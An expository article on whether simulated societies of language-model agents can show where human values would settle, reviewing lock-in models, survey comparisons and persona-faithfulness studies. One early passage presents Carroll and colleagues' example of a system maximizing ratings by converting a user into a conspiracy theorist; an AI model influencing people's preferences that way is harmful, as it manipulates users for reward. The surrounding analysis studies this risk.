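# Using societies of language-model agents to test where human values would settle

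## What the test asks and what it assumes

A simulated society is a population of language-model agents that influence one another over many rounds. To make an agent, a researcher prompts a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to act as one member of a group, usually with a memory of what has happened to that member so far. Researchers have used such populations to study cooperation, polarization and the formation of norms. They might also help with a problem in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act on the values people hold. AI systems are now among the things that change those values. If developers align a system with values it helped to bring about, a good fit between the two is weak evidence that people would have come to those values anyway. A different set of values might have been just as stable, with a different system that fit it equally well. Researchers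 can't rerun a real society to see whether it would have settled elsewhere, but they can rerun a simulated one as often as their budget allows.

### Values that confirm themselves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simple example. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob is averse to them at first and rates the first exposure at −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and while he is one, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he becomes averse to them again. In either state, Bob prefers the policy that would keep him in that state.

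A system that maximizes Bob's current ratings will always expose him to conspiracy theories over any horizon longer than two steps, because one bad rating leads to a string of good ones. If developers instead record his preferences once and train on the record, the system keeps him in the state he was in when they recorded them. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining on fresh preferences may not help either, since Bob will want more conspiracy theories once he is converted. They also note that the influence can look desirable in a different example with the same mathematics. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with a statistics course that Bob dreads and then enjoys, the system is acting like a good teacher.

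The theory of performative prediction studies predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) starts with a published forecast ŷ between 0 and 1 and the outcome R(ŷ) that it causes. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). When R is continuous, at least one such forecast must exist, and there may be several. Similarly, a machine-learning model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that people generate after its release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data there do not refute the model, though a better model may exist.

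Repeated retraining leads to a single stable point under some conditions. The main one is ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how strongly the training loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to the data. Each retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. The guarantee doesn't hold without these conditions, and large neural networks lack the curvature the theorem requires. So the theory lends credibility to the idea of self-confirming states, but it doesn't determine how many a society with chatbots would have.

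In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask, "What equilibrium will this dynamic process reach?" In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI adviser estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and passes on an overall belief, and the adviser pools these beliefs and broadcasts the result. People then treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser puts on each person and λ₂ the weight each person puts on the adviser. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, the probability that the group converges on the truth is zero, however many measurements people take, and the group instead becomes confident in a shared wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

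That result is about facts, where "wrong" has a clear meaning. To study opinions, Qiu and colleagues built a society of 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted an authority that summarized the agents' own views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents converged near one end of the scale. Qiu and colleagues call the setup simplified and list real-life forces that counteract this, such as fact-checking.

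The loop can also split a society. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues fine-tuned paired copies of the same model on synthetic feedback. One copy's feedback came from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other's from an audience of 90% Republicans. Depending on the model family, the copies then chose different answers on 12% to 41% of unseen survey questions with large partisan gaps. In a smaller test, with one run per condition, pooling the feedback across parties cut the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. So whether there is one endpoint or two may depend on a company's decision about which users' feedback trains which model. Törnberg and colleagues also give a good reason to use simulation, which is that the outcome depends on many cycles of choice, feedback and adaptation that no one-shot experiment can observe.

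Historians already face this difficulty without AI. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts that scholars of abolition have long had to ask whether economic change or Enlightenment ideas had already doomed slavery, or whether it would have lasted for generations without the abolitionists. The philosopher William MacAskill, drawing heavily on Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital*, argues that it would have lasted. Only one history happened, so each side has to argue from judgments about what would have happened otherwise.

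### Equilibria, attractors and basins

Suppose a country has no traffic law, and each driver takes whichever side most drivers took the day before. If 60% keep right today, everybody soon keeps right, and if only 40% do, everybody soon keeps left. Both outcomes are attractors, states towards which the system moves from many starting points. The basin of attraction of "everybody keeps right" is the set of starting points that end there, which here means every split with more than half the drivers on the right. An exact half-and-half split would also persist, but one driver switching sides would upset it, so it is an equilibrium but not an attractor.

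A value equilibrium is a distribution of values in a society that the society's own processes of influence keep in place. Those processes include upbringing, argument, imitation, punishment and, more recently, conversation with chatbots. An equilibrium can include disagreement, such as a lasting 70:30 split over a moral question.

Now suppose the country imports cars with the steering wheel on the left, which makes keeping right slightly more convenient. Meeting a driver on the same side is worth 1.5 on the right and 1 on the left, and drivers pick the side with the higher expected payoff. If a share p of drivers keep right, the expected payoff is 1.5p on the right and 1 − p on the left, so drivers move right whenever p is above 0.4. The right-hand basin has grown from half of the possible starting shares to three-fifths. Anyone who reran the country from evenly spread starts would see the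 right win 60% of the time, and this effect of the imported cars would look like evidence of what drivers value.

The outcome for a country this simple can be worked out by hand, but not when chance, history and the network of who meets whom matter. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) gives the standard argument that equilibrium analysis can find the stable points but cannot predict which one a population will reach given its history and network. Its simulations therefore follow 200 individual agents for 200 periods.

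### How a language-model agent works

Researchers simulated societies long before language models existed. The older method, agent-based modelling, gives each agent a hand-written rule like the drivers' rule above. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) highlights an insight from this method, Robert Axelrod's 1986 finding that norms can emerge among self-interested agents. But researchers using hand-written rules have to specify in advance how an agent changes its mind. People change their minds about values partly by talking, and agents built on language models can talk to each other.

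At each turn, the software typically starts by assembling a prompt for the agent. The prompt contains a persona, such as "a 58-year-old farmer, religious, wary of government", followed by a record of the agent's earlier interactions and then the present situation. For example, a neighbour has argued for a new rule, and the agent must reply. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, the software draws one, and these two steps repeat until the reply is complete. The software then delivers the reply to the neighbour and adds the exchange to both agents' records.

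Designs vary widely in how detailed the agents are. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the agents in the convention experiments have no persona and remember only their last five interactions. The experimenters already speak of basins of attraction, but they explicitly do not treat the agents as stand-ins for people. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a richer design, a town of 25 agents with memories, daily routines and social lives.

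In the usual prompted design, the model itself does not change during a run. When an agent "revises a value", the text in its prompt has changed and the model has responded to the new text. The software samples replies at random, so two runs from the same start can diverge. Rerunning with only a new random seed shows how much of the outcome is due to chance, while rerunning with a different starting distribution of values shows how much depends on history. A claim about basins of attraction requires varying the starting distribution, with several seeds for each start.

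### What many reruns might show

If a researcher runs the society several hundred times from widely different starts, all the runs may end with about the same values. This might seem to show that the society would have reached these values whatever its history, including whatever its first AI systems happened to encourage. If so, a developer who aligns a system with these values is not aligning it with values that arose by chance.

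The runs may instead end in several places. That would suggest that the values depend on the path, and the boundaries between basins would then be the interesting thing to study, since a modest push from an AI system near a boundary could decide the outcome. Values might also cycle or drift without settling, in which case "the values this society would settle on" refers to nothing. Or the runs might have been too short for the values to settle. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) capped each run at 50 rounds, partly to save money, and some of its populations were still going at the cap.

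A common endpoint is the most attractive of these results and the easiest to misread, because it can have causes unrelated to the merit of the value. In the same fishing-lake experiments, populations built on claude-sonnet-4 or gpt-4o typically levelled off near round 30, largely regardless of the norm they started with, while populations built on deepseek-r1 often reached the cap. Someone who had tried only one of these models would have seen that the starting norm hardly affected the outcome, and could have mistaken that outcome for a property of the society rather than of the model.

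*AI Agent Behavioral Science* reports that agents who hear one another's opinions converge towards the scientific consensus, and likens this to collective wisdom among people. The comparison may be right. But the scientific consensus presumably appeared many times in the model's training text, so the agents would tend to drift towards it whether or not the group had any collective wisdom.

The set-up of a simulation can also determine where the agents settle. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. They changed the layout of the persona from prose to a list or a table, but not its content. With gpt-5.2, this changed the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points,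 over 30 runs per condition. With another model, it changed the rate by 1 point. Repeating the simulation with the same layout doesn't guard against this effect, because it is present in every run.

Even when agents reach agreement by interacting, it can be unclear what kind of agreement it is. People may all contribute to a common fund because they think they should, or because they expect everyone else to. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that these two kinds of agreement look identical from behaviour alone but differ in how stable they are. It proposes asking each agent privately, every round, what it expects others to do and what it thinks they approve of. There is also a problem with measuring a value's basin of attraction, the range of starting points from which a society settles on it. The basin can be very large because the value is good or because people are easily converted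 to it, and its size doesn't distinguish the two.

### What the inference assumes

To get from "the simulated society settled here" to "the real one would", a researcher needs at least five things to be true.

1. The simulated population resembles the real one, in the spread of its values as well as in the averages. Researchers can check this in part with silicon samples, sets of model-generated answers that they compare with human surveys.

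2. Its members hold and revise values as people do. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that a persona leaves most of a person unspecified, so that many different decision rules would produce equally plausible text. They add that prompted agents may be consistent for a while and then drift over long interactions. The test consists of long interactions.

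3. Influence works as it does among people. A good part of human influence does not pass through conversation at all. Li and Tao mention moderation policies, recommendation algorithms, voting rules and enforcement, any of which can change where a population ends up while everyone's underlying preferences stay the same. A society of agents who only exchange messages leaves these out.

4. The starting points cover the relevant range. If one start in twenty leads to some rare endpoint, then 20 randomly chosen reruns have a 36% chance of missing it entirely (0.95²⁰), and 60 reruns still have about a 5% chance. Covering the range is also a matter of judgment, since a start that no real society could occupy tells nobody much.

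5. The endpoint comes from the interaction and not from the model. A language model that plays the British public of 1780 has read how the story of abolition ended. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, set out the general condition: to extend a model's measured accuracy to new cases, a researcher normally has to know that those cases were not in its training data. The largest commercial models tend to imitate people best, and their makers typically do not release that data.

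Current practice is not well suited to establishing these assumptions. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on language-model simulations used believability as their main form of validation. Believability provides a little evidence about the second assumption and almost none about the rest. Ye and colleagues propose that exploratory probes should require the least evidence, claims about mechanisms more, and policy advice the most. A claim that AI should be aligned with the values a simulation settles on would require evidence near the top of that scale.

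The later steps of the test take up the assumptions in turn. The researcher checks the population against surveys, then checks how single agents hold and change their values, and only then lets them interact and reruns the society. Next, the researcher looks for what produced the endpoint and compares the results with human groups, including the few that experimenters have managed to rerun. The fifth assumption deserves the most suspicion because its failure can look like success. When one of the others fails, the results will often look odd, but a model that supplies the endpoint itself can produce the same answer from every start, as a successful test would.

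## Build the population and check it against surveys

The first assumption, that the simulated population resembles the real one, is the easiest to check, because real people have already answered surveys about their values. Most researchers who compare silicon samples with surveys hope to replace costly human respondents. A test of value equilibria uses the comparison more narrowly, to check whether the simulated society starts with roughly the same values as the real one.

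### From survey respondent to persona

A researcher takes each respondent's traits, such as age, sex, education and income, from a real survey, and software writes each set of traits into a persona. Using real respondents preserves the combinations of traits found in the population. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built personas this way from a 2012 American survey on the arts. They told the model the year, described a respondent by seven traits and asked which of 17 kinds of music that person liked. Because a model's replies to the same prompt vary, they collected 60 for each of the 9,249 respondents, 554,940 in all. The last step is to compare this silicon sample with the respondents' own answers.

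The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023) by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. As Li, Li and Qiu (2025) recount in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Argyle's team gave GPT-3 first-person backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey. On average, the simulated voters had a 39.1% probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the survey. This was striking at the time, though the backstories included party and ideology, which already predict most people's votes.

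*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, was an influential early criticism. They simulated respondents to the same survey, and every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human one. This is a lenient standard, because if people's answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, a simulated average could be 29 points off and still pass. The simulated answers also varied too little, and the relations between people's traits and their opinions were often wrong. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that 48% of the regression coefficients in the 2024 study, which measure how strongly an opinion depends on a trait, diverged substantially from the human data, with 32% changing direction.

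So a silicon sample can match the group averages and still be wrong about the spread of answers, the links between them, or the answers of particular individuals. The models have changed a great deal since those two studies, but researchers still have to check all four separately.

### Group averages

Silicon samples tend to match averages best, but even their averages can be far off. In the arts survey, people liked 24% of the 17 genres on average. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each overestimated this by about 22 percentage points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 16. Only 19% of people said they liked folk music, compared with 82% of GPT-4.1's simulated respondents. Ma and colleagues tested the common explanation that models simulate affluent, educated white people best and misjudge everyone else. The results mostly contradicted it, since the simulated answers fitted richer, white and more educated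 respondents slightly worse. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. If the same tendency to say yes extends to moral questions, a simulated society would start out more approving than the real one.

Comparisons like this one usually cover a single survey and a few models. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSDataBench, a benchmark that tests 15 models on five types of statistical pattern, using real data from seven social surveys. The models showed clear limitations when their prompts contained little information about each person. Preliminary results suggest that domain-specific training can significantly improve their realism.

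A society also changes over time, so it helps to know whether a model can predict how people respond to events. The best evidence comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), which covers 70 preregistered US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 answered as simulated participants in each condition, and the difference in its answers between conditions gave the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, with 476 effects, reported a correlation of 0.85, as Cummins (2025) notes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't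 be the main explanation.

The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that GPT-4 estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that human forecasters overestimate in the same way. Correlations were also lower in a second archive, which contained 15 very large studies with 606 effects. A researcher who wants to know which of two messages will persuade more people can still use the doubled estimates, but they are a bigger problem in a simulated society, where messages persuade agents repeatedly.

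### The spread of answers

The survey firm Verasight asked 2,000 US adults questions that pollsters and market researchers had submitted in December 2025. It then had a language model answer for the same people, given their demographic traits. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that 43% of the people called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in today's job market, while the model gave that answer for all of them. The model missed the 20% who found a degree extremely important and the 5% who found it very unimportant.

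Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a reason to publicize such failures. But Ma and colleagues list it among the firms trying out synthetic panels, so its motive may not be simple self-interest. In any case, the loss is too large to be a matter of presentation.

Li and colleagues found severe homogenization in GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration. Their proposed explanation is that if training rewards the model for matching people's beliefs, the model learns to give only the most common answer. Let pᵢ be the share of people who hold belief i, and qᵢ the probability that the model answers with it. The chance that the model matches a randomly chosen person is Σ pᵢqᵢ, which is highest when the model always gives the most common answer. With a 60:40 split, a model that copies the split matches 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model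 that always gives the majority answer matches 60% of the time.

In their initial training, language models learn from a logarithmic score, Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is highest when the model's probabilities qᵢ equal the true shares pᵢ, so this training rewards copying the split. The explanation seems more plausible for the later tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, when people rate whole answers. It also doesn't fit all of Verasight's results. When asked how often it had been easy to get healthcare, 43% of people said "always", the most common answer, and 7% said "never", but none of the simulated respondents gave either answer. The model seems to have avoided the ends of the scale, whether or not many people chose them.

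The loss was milder in a study of Taiwanese voters by Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. They gave three language models each person's answers to 28 survey questions and had them predict the answers to 14 others. They measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones, so a value below 1 means lost variety. The models averaged between 0.67 and 0.85. A random forest, a conventional statistical method trained on other respondents to the same survey, averaged 0.72. So part of the loss seems to come from predicting people on limited information, whatever the method.

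However, the loss was much worse on one question about political values, which asked whether it would be good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections. The language models' ratios on this question were between 0.32 and 0.46, even though the prompts included information on how the population's answers were distributed. The random forest's ratio was even lower, at 0.20.

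A silicon sample that varies less than the real population can settle somewhere different, even if its average is exactly right. Suppose 100 people live under an old norm, and each will openly reject it once a certain number of others, their threshold, have done so. In the real population the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, which makes the average 49.5. The person with threshold 0 rejects the norm unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have rejected it. In the silicon sample, half the agents have a threshold of 49 and half have 50. The average is still 49.5, but nobody goes first, so the norm survives no matter how many times the simulation is rerun from that start. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed cascades of this kind in 1978.

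The simulation can fail even if it misrepresents only a few people. If we raise the thresholds of the five most willing rebels in the real population to 50, the average rises only from 49.5 to 51.9 and the other 95 people are unchanged, but again nobody goes first. So people with rare views, whom silicon samples tend to drop, may decide whether an equilibrium lasts.

### Links between answers

People's opinions are loosely related, and a persuasive neighbour often starts from a view that both sides already share. Each agent in a simulated society therefore needs a realistic combination of views. Ma and colleagues checked this for all 136 pairs of musical genres using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association between liking one genre and liking the other) to 1 (a perfect association). The associations in the silicon samples were essentially uncorrelated with those among people (r = 0.06).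 For example, the association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 among people but 0.04 in the silicon samples. Hip-hop and bluegrass were barely associated among people (0.07) but strongly associated in the silicon samples (0.61).

The average strength of association was nearly the same in the silicon samples (0.25) as among people (0.26), so checking only that average would have missed the problem. Some of the problem probably comes from the inflated averages. About 96% of GPT-4.1's simulated respondents liked classic rock, and a taste that nearly everyone shares can't separate people whose other tastes differ.

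Silicon samples also often exaggerate the links between traits and answers. In the arts survey, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, after adjustment for other traits, and the silicon samples added 45 points to that gap. In Verasight's healthcare question, 33% of people with incomes below $50,000 said it was "usually" easy to get care, as did 34% of those with incomes above $150,000. In the silicon sample, the figures were 0% and 96%.

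A society built from such agents would start as a set of blocs whose members nearly agree with each other and disagree sharply with other blocs. Many models of opinion change would then predict lasting polarization, because agents who mostly talk to similar agents would rarely hear a different view. The real population, in which rich and poor give much the same answers, might not polarize, so researchers could mistake an error in the starting population for a finding about the society.

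### Individual answers and digital twins

Ku and colleagues also measured how often each method predicted a person's exact answer, and how much of the spread it kept:

| Method | What it used | Exact matches | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | No personal information | 46.6% | – |
| Logistic regression | Demographic traits | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | Demographic traits and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |
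| Qwen3.5 27B | Demographic traits and 28 answers | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Demographic traits and 28 answers | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | Demographic traits and 28 answers | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The first two rows count against personas built from demographics alone. Predictions from five demographic traits beat guessing the most common answer by less than half a percentage point, even with a method trained on the same population, because people of the same age, sex and education disagree too much. A demographic persona can perhaps represent a typical member of a group, but it contains little information about any particular member. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports a similar problem on the European Social Survey.

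Giving the language models people's other answers improved their predictions, even without training on the survey. The improvement depended heavily on the topic. The models correctly predicted which party people thought would best improve welfare 67% of the time, about as often as the random forest. They correctly predicted where people stood between independence and unification with China 23% of the time, against 56% for the random forest. The second question's 11-point scale makes exact matches harder, but the random forest was predicting on the same scale.

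Evasiveness caused by safety training is at best part of the explanation for the models' poor accuracy on this sensitive question. When Ku and colleagues tested versions of the models without that training, Gemma3's accuracy on the question rose from 12.0% to 18.5%, but gpt-oss's fell from 28.2% to 18.6%. The models were worst at placing people on the main divide in Taiwanese politics, which a simulation of Taiwan's values would have to get right.

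A digital twin is an agent built to imitate one particular person, using an interview or the person's past answers. In the best-known example, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave each agent the material from one interview. People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park's team asked them the same questions again two weeks later and compared the twins' accuracy with the people's own consistency. Hullman and colleagues report that on the General Social Survey, a large American survey of attitudes, the twins matched people's original answers 85% as often as the people themselves did. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, the twins matched 68%. Toubia and colleagues (2025) studied 2,058 people and got a similar score of 88% on experiments from behavioural economics.

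These scores are hard to interpret without a simple baseline. If the Taiwanese respondents would also have repeated 80% of their answers, Qwen3.5 would score 65% on the same scale, while giving everyone the most common answer would score 58%. More recent evidence is also less favourable to digital twins. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which the twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

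For a value-equilibrium test, the twins may not need to be that accurate, because one twin's errors can offset another's and still leave the society with the right mix of views. A simpler way to get the starting mix right is to write people's actual survey answers about religion, family or politics into the personas, so that the model fills in only what the survey didn't cover. The society then starts with the right distribution of views on the surveyed questions, provided the agents act on the answers they are given.

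### How a few choices change the sample

Building a silicon sample involves many small decisions with no obvious right answer. Cummins tested the effect of four of them: which of nine models to use, how random its replies should be (or how much effort it should put into reasoning), how much demographic information to include, and whether to ask the questions all at once, scale by scale or one by one. Each of the 252 resulting configurations simulated the same 85 people, who had answered two psychological questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans.

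The configurations differed substantially in how well they ranked the participants, reproduced the distribution of their answers and estimated the correlation between the two questionnaires. A configuration that did well on one of these often did poorly on another, so there was no best one to recommend. With only 85 people, the human correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, and different configurations might have done well with a different sample. But the small sample doesn't explain the differences between configurations, since they all simulated the same people.

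Cummins worries that this freedom could let researchers get almost any result they like. The risk is greater in a simulated society, because researchers have more choices to make and no human endpoint to compare with. A researcher might try six configurations, get messy results from five, and report only the sixth, in which the society settles on tolerance. They may do this without any dishonesty, because it is natural to assume that messy results come from a bug. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing several defensible configurations before looking at any endpoint and reporting all of them. If the endpoint changes with the configuration, they have learned more about the simulation than about the society.

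### Calibration with human data

Most researchers who defend silicon samples use what Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation. They show that a model's answers match people's where both are available, then trust the model in similar cases without human answers. They may also try to improve the model first. For example, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Their strongest model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the distributions of human answers in studies not included in its training data.

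This sort of improvement is useful, but it doesn't guarantee a good match in the next case. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the reported main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. The first figure alone would therefore be misleading, because the models may produce effects for most things rather than predict which ones influence people.

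Statistical calibration instead uses human answers to correct the model's estimate. Suppose a model answers for 10,000 profiles and 70% of them support some policy. The researcher also surveys 500 real people, drawn at random from the same population, and has the model answer for them too. Of these 500 people, 55% support the policy, but the model says 68%. The model is 13 points too high where the researcher can check it, so the calibrated estimate is 70% − 13 = 57%. In general:

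calibrated estimate = (average model answer for all the profiles) + (average human answer − average model answer, for the surveyed people)

With a proper random sample, the model's bias cancels out on average, however bad the model is. But a bad model doesn't help, because the correction is then about as uncertain as a survey of 500 people without any model. If ρ is the correlation between the model's answers and people's, weighting the model's answers optimally reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by at most a quarter, which is equivalent to surveying a third more people, while a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by at most 4%. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several estimators of this kind improve precision, and how to divide a budget between human answers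 and model predictions.

### Why the correction stops at the first round

Calibration corrects the estimate but doesn't change the agents. A researcher who learns that support is 57% rather than 70% still doesn't know which agents should change their minds. Writing real answers into the personas solves this for the starting state, but when the agents talk to one another in the next round, the uncorrected model determines what they say and whom they believe.

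To calibrate round 30, the researcher would need answers from real people who had been through the same 30 rounds. Nobody has these for a whole society, and anyone who did would have little need for the simulation. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measurements of something that exists now from forecasts of something that hasn't happened yet. A silicon sample of today's opinions stands in for a measurement, while the endpoint of a simulated society is a forecast. Unlike an election forecast, which can eventually be checked against the vote count, this one can never be checked, because it concerns the values a society would have had without its first AI systems.

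A good match with surveys may be only weak evidence that the agents respond to influence as people do. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models simulate the participants in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. They measured how closely the simulated answers resembled human ones and how accurately the same answers reproduced the effects of the treatments. The two measures were only weakly correlated, and choosing models or prompts for their realism sometimes made the estimated effects worse. A researcher who picks the configuration that best fits a survey may therefore be picking a worse one for everything after the first round.

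Errors in how agents respond can also change the kind of outcome a society reaches. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, people and their AI adviser lock into a shared error when they weight each other's views so heavily that (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1. With 99 people and both weights at 0.08, the product is about 0.63. Suppose simulated people overreact to the adviser as much as GPT-4's simulated participants overreacted to experimental treatments, doubling their weight on it, λ₂, to 0.16. The product rises to about 1.27, so even a simulation that started with the real group's exact opinions would show it locked into a shared error that the real group could have avoided.

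## Check that agents hold their assigned values and revise them as people do

An agent whose persona contains a real respondent's survey answers may repeat them correctly when asked but not express those values in the simulation, where it influences other agents by talking to them. For example, it may call religion very important on a questionnaire but argue about the retirement age as a secular economist would. So the researcher also has to check that agents express their values in conversation, keep them when nothing has happened that would change a person's mind, and revise them for the kinds of reasons that change people's minds.

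Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether agents express their assigned values (instantiation) and whether they keep them (retention). They found that agents mostly kept the values they started with, but that these were often not the values in their personas.

### A test with the World Values Survey

Atif and colleagues built personas from about 1,200 respondents to the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and well-being in countries around the world. They used each respondent's answers to ten questions to place that person high, middle or low on two dimensions. One runs from traditional values (religion, authority, family) to secular-rational values (science, individual choice), and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, trust, participation).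 Each persona contained these two positions, a short biography and a randomly chosen communication style.

Pairs of agents from different cultural backgrounds then discussed one of 15 topics suited to their occupation, such as irrigation limits for farmers or automation for shop workers. Before each reply, the agent had to infer its partner's values and decide whether to adopt any of them. Afterward, a model summarized the conversation and how far it had shifted each agent's values, and the software added this summary to the agents' later prompts. The simulation included about 4,000 conversations, or about six per agent.

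Atif and colleagues had another model, Gemini-3-Flash, read the transcripts and rate each agent on a five-point scale for each dimension, with "balanced" in the middle. An agent counted as faithful if its first two conversations fitted its assigned position. The strict standard required the agent to lean towards its assigned side, while the lenient standard also accepted "balanced". An agent counted as having drifted if the rating for its whole history differed from the rating for its first two conversations.

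| Model | Faithful at the start (strict / lenient) | Drifted later (strict / lenient) | Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (assigned: 10.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% / 52.5% | 1.9% / 0.8% | 18.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% / 47.5% | 3.9% / 1.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% / 37.1% | 6.4% / 2.4% | 39.2% |

On the strict standard, more than half the agents failed at the start with every model, and fewer than 7% drifted afterwards. The society's mix of values ended far from the survey's. The share of agents with balanced positions on both dimensions fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%, while the traditional and survival-oriented group grew with every model. Some rare combinations, such as secular values with a survival orientation, also became more common, so the agents did not all end up in one group.

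Atif and colleagues write that repeated interactions can distort the distribution of values, but their drift figures suggest that most of the distortion came earlier. With Gemini, the traditional and survival-oriented group grew by 27 percentage points although fewer than 4% of agents drifted, so most of the newcomers must already have been in that group in their first two conversations. A researcher who compared only the assigned values with the final ones would see a moderate society become traditional and survival-oriented, and might mistake the result for an attractor.

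Some personas failed much more often than others. A persuasive communication style multiplied the odds of unfaithfulness by about five with GPT-4o and by about three with the other two models. Atif and colleagues conjecture that an instruction to persuade brings out a generic way of arguing that the model learned in training. Personas with a middle position on a dimension also failed more often than those with a clear leaning. Both findings are a problem for studies of social influence, which depend heavily on persuaders and on people in the middle.

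Removing all demographic details from the personas raised strict faithfulness to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Perhaps the models infer values from a persona's country, age and religion, and these inferred values override the ones stated in the persona. But this run used only 82 personas, chosen to cover every combination of values, so its mix of profiles differed from the main run's. Some profiles are much easier to express than others, so the different mix could explain part of the rise. Drift was also slightly higher in this run, but only by one or two personas per model, which is too few to mean much.

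### How much depends on the judge

All these figures depend on Gemini-3-Flash correctly identifying values in short exchanges about topics like retail automation. As a check, two human annotators rated 40 of the conversations. Their agreement with Gemini-3-Flash was 0.41 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement with GPT-5.2, the other candidate judge, was only 0.10. Gemini-3-Flash also agreed much more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35), so the human standard is uncertain too.

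Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate and put more weight on the contrast between frequent failure at the start and rare drift later. But the way they used the judge may exaggerate this contrast. The judge's errors make faithful agents look unfaithful. If an agent has to match on both dimensions and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, independently, only 64% of perfectly faithful agents will pass. Drift, on the other hand, is harder to detect because the judge rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single reply, which encourages consistent ratings. The overlap between them also makes drift harder to detect, since the first two conversations make up about a third of the average agent's history.

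The topics are another possible source of error. Many concern jobs, pensions and prices, and even people with strong self-expression values would probably talk about economic security when discussing unemployment benefits. The real survey respondents never held these conversations, so it is unclear how many of them would have passed the test.

Still, at least some of the failure seems to come from the agents rather than the judge. The same judge rated all three models' agents on the same topics, and Gemma's were faithful 12 percentage points less often than the others. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash are old models and Gemma-4-E4B is a small one, so newer and larger models may do better.

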